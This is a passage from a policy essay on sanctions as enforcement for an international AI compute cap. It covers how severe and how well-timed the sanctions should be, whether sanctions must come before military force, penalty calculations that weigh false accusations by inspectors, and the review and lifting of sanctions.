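Hufbauer and colleagues advise senders to impose severe sanctions at once, because gradual ones give the target time to find other suppliers and rally the public. This makes sense if the sanction depends on economic shock, but it is dangerous when the sender hasn't worked out who will be hurt. Assembling a coalition also takes time, and as they admit, getting many governments to agree often weakens the sanctions. Refusals to sell chips are easier to prepare in advance, since a few supplier countries can agree on the rule before anyone breaks it.

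A sanction may be useful just for the delay it causes. If withholding chips holds up a project for 18 months and safety researchers use the time well, the sanction has done some good even if the government never changes its policy. Most researchers who calculate success rates for sanctions would count that as a failure. But when a sanction causes delay by making a country poor, people die from it every month, whether or not anyone uses the time well.

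### Must sanctions come before force?

If the country already has its chips and nothing else can stop the project in time, the coalition may consider a military strike. The draft agreements require sanctions or similar measures first, except in emergencies. This follows the old principle that war must be a last resort.

Aloyo argues that the principle of last resort should be abandoned. Taken literally, it would require a government to try everything else before going to war, and there is always something else to try. He thinks the most plausible version requires only that a government try peaceful measures with a reasonable chance of success, and give them a reasonable time. He objects even to this version, using a hypothetical case in which a war and a set of sanctions are equally likely to achieve a just aim. The war would kill 50,000 people and the sanctions 100,000, and half of those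 killed in each case would be innocent. The principle would require the sanctions, although they would kill twice as many innocent people.

In his second example, sanctions have a 51 percent chance of working and war a 95 percent chance, with the same risk to innocent people. The adversary grows stronger while the sanctions run, so a later war would kill far more people. A government watching a data centre being built is in a very similar situation.

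Aloyo supports his argument with Gordon's estimate that the embargo on Iraq killed between 200,000 and 500,000 people, which relied partly on surveys that are now discredited. CEPR's *New Study Estimates Over Half a Million People Die Each Year* claims that unilateral sanctions kill roughly as many people worldwide each year as wars do, including civilians. Even if that comparison is right, it does not show that a typical sanction is as deadly as a typical war, because far more people live under sanctions than in war zones. But Aloyo's argument requires only that some sanctions are deadlier than some uses of force, which is surely true.

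The usual defence of the rule that war must be a last resort is that war is unpredictable. Aloyo replies that governments don't need a separate rule, because they should allow for this by estimating success and harm cautiously. But a government that wants to bomb something is likely to overestimate its chances, so it is useful to have a rule that makes it wait whatever its own estimates are. A sanction imposed on bad evidence can also be lifted after a month, before most of the harm has happened.

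In the example, suppose a strike on the data centre would kill 300 people and risk a war that would kill a million. If the chance of war is below about 8 percent, the strike's expected death toll is lower than the embargo's 80,000. If the country has nuclear weapons and a war would kill 50 million, the chance would have to be below about 0.16 percent. The strike is also more likely to stop the project. Its expected death toll would still be much higher than the chip refusal's unless the chance of war were almost zero.

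I think Aloyo is right that sanctions shouldn't automatically come before force, because an embargo can be worse than a strike. The drafts should require a government to try less harmful measures before more harmful ones, starting with those that deny the project what it needs. They should keep a strong presumption against force, since a strike can start a war and a mistaken strike can't be undone. They shouldn't require an embargo that nobody expects to work.

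Hufbauer and colleagues describe cases in which leaders knew early on that sanctions would fail but imposed them anyway, because they had to try them before using force. A travel ban imposed for this reason does little harm, but an embargo makes civilians suffer so that a government can say it tried sanctions first.

### Penalties that keep countries out

The threat of severe sanctions might deter a country from breaking the limit, which would be better than imposing them. But countries have to agree to join the agreement, and they may refuse if inspectors sometimes accuse innocent countries.

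Suppose a country could gain $2 billion by cheating, and inspectors catch half of all cheats but also wrongly accuse 2 percent of honest members. Cheating then raises the chance of a penalty by 48 percentage points, so the penalty has to exceed about $4.2 billion to deter it. Suppose also that membership is worth $300 million more to the country than staying out, before counting the risk of a false accusation. An honest country will join as long as the penalty is below $15 billion, because 2 percent of $15 billion is $300 million. Any penalty between about $4.2 billion and $15 billion would therefore deter cheating without keeping honest countries out.

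If inspectors wrongly accuse 10 percent of honest members, the penalty has to exceed $5 billion to deter cheating, but honest countries will stay out if it exceeds $3 billion, so no penalty can both deter cheating and keep honest countries in. Better inspections solve this problem, but harsher penalties don't.

The calculations treat a country as a single decision-maker that bears all its own losses. But a ruler may care little about losses that fall on the poor, while a parliament debating whether to join the agreement will care a great deal. An embargo could therefore discourage honest democracies from joining without deterring the dictatorship it was meant for. A penalty that deprived the ruler of his own project or money would be more likely to deter him.

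A coalition could also make joining more attractive by penalising countries that stay out. Finke expects the members of an AI agreement to press the rest to sign. He also warns that a country with too little freedom to leave an agreement becomes more likely to break it. A government that joined only to escape sanctions is an obvious candidate to do so, and as a member it would have a good idea of where inspectors look.

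### Review dates and conditions for lifting

Sanctions often stay in place after the reasons for them have gone. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, 5.4 percent of those begun in the 1950s are still in force. Hufbauer and colleagues, citing Iraq and Haiti, complain that governments plan carefully how to impose sanctions but give little thought to ending them or restoring normal trade afterwards.

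One reason is that the demands are often unclear, so the target may not know how to comply. A Tufts University faculty article compares the sanctions on Iraq between the two Gulf wars with those the United States reimposed on Iran in 2018. It finds that both did crippling economic damage without producing any observable concessions, and identifies the failure to state clear demands as an underrated obstacle.

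Demands on an AI project, such as stopping a training run and admitting inspectors, are specific enough to publish when the sanctions begin. The sender should also say which sanctions it will lift after each step, so that a firm that shuts down its cluster doesn't have to wait months for a political settlement before it gets relief.

Sabatini and Isard (2025), writing for the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, propose a regular review, perhaps annual, of the intended and unintended consequences of sanctions. The review would include businesses and governments that share the aim but haven't imposed sanctions. An annual review is too slow for a project that could finish in two years. In the invented case, the sender could review the chip refusal every six months and any banking sanctions every 60 days. If it reviewed the banking sanctions only once a year, 15,000 people could die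 between reviews.

The sanctions should expire unless the sender votes to renew them. One permanent member of the Security Council could keep the embargo on Iraq going by vetoing its removal. If renewal must be unanimous, however, one reluctant member of a coalition can threaten to let the sanctions lapse. The European Union has to renew its economic sanctions on Russia every six months by unanimous agreement, and Hungary has used the renewals to bargain. When sanctions kill people, the risk of ending them too early is better than the risk of keeping them too long. A coalition could still let a simple majority renew a narrow refusal to sell chips, since a mistake there does much less harm.

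The sender should lift a sanction if the target complies, if the evidence turns out to be wrong, if civilian harm passes the warning levels set beforehand, or if the project finishes anyway. Senders are most likely to ignore the last reason. Once the model exists, a sanction meant to prevent its training has failed, and keeping it in place only punishes the country. The sender may then want the model deleted or kept under guard, but a sanction for that new purpose needs a new decision with its own estimate of the harm.

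The AI limit may also change. Finke surveyed eight international arrangements, including the main nuclear treaties, and found that none specified conditions for ending its restrictions once they had achieved their purpose. He recommends that an AI agreement run for five years, with a possible two-year extension, while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax the cap. If the cap rises, a project that exceeded the old cap may become lawful, and the sanctions on it should end that day unless it is still hiding from inspectors.
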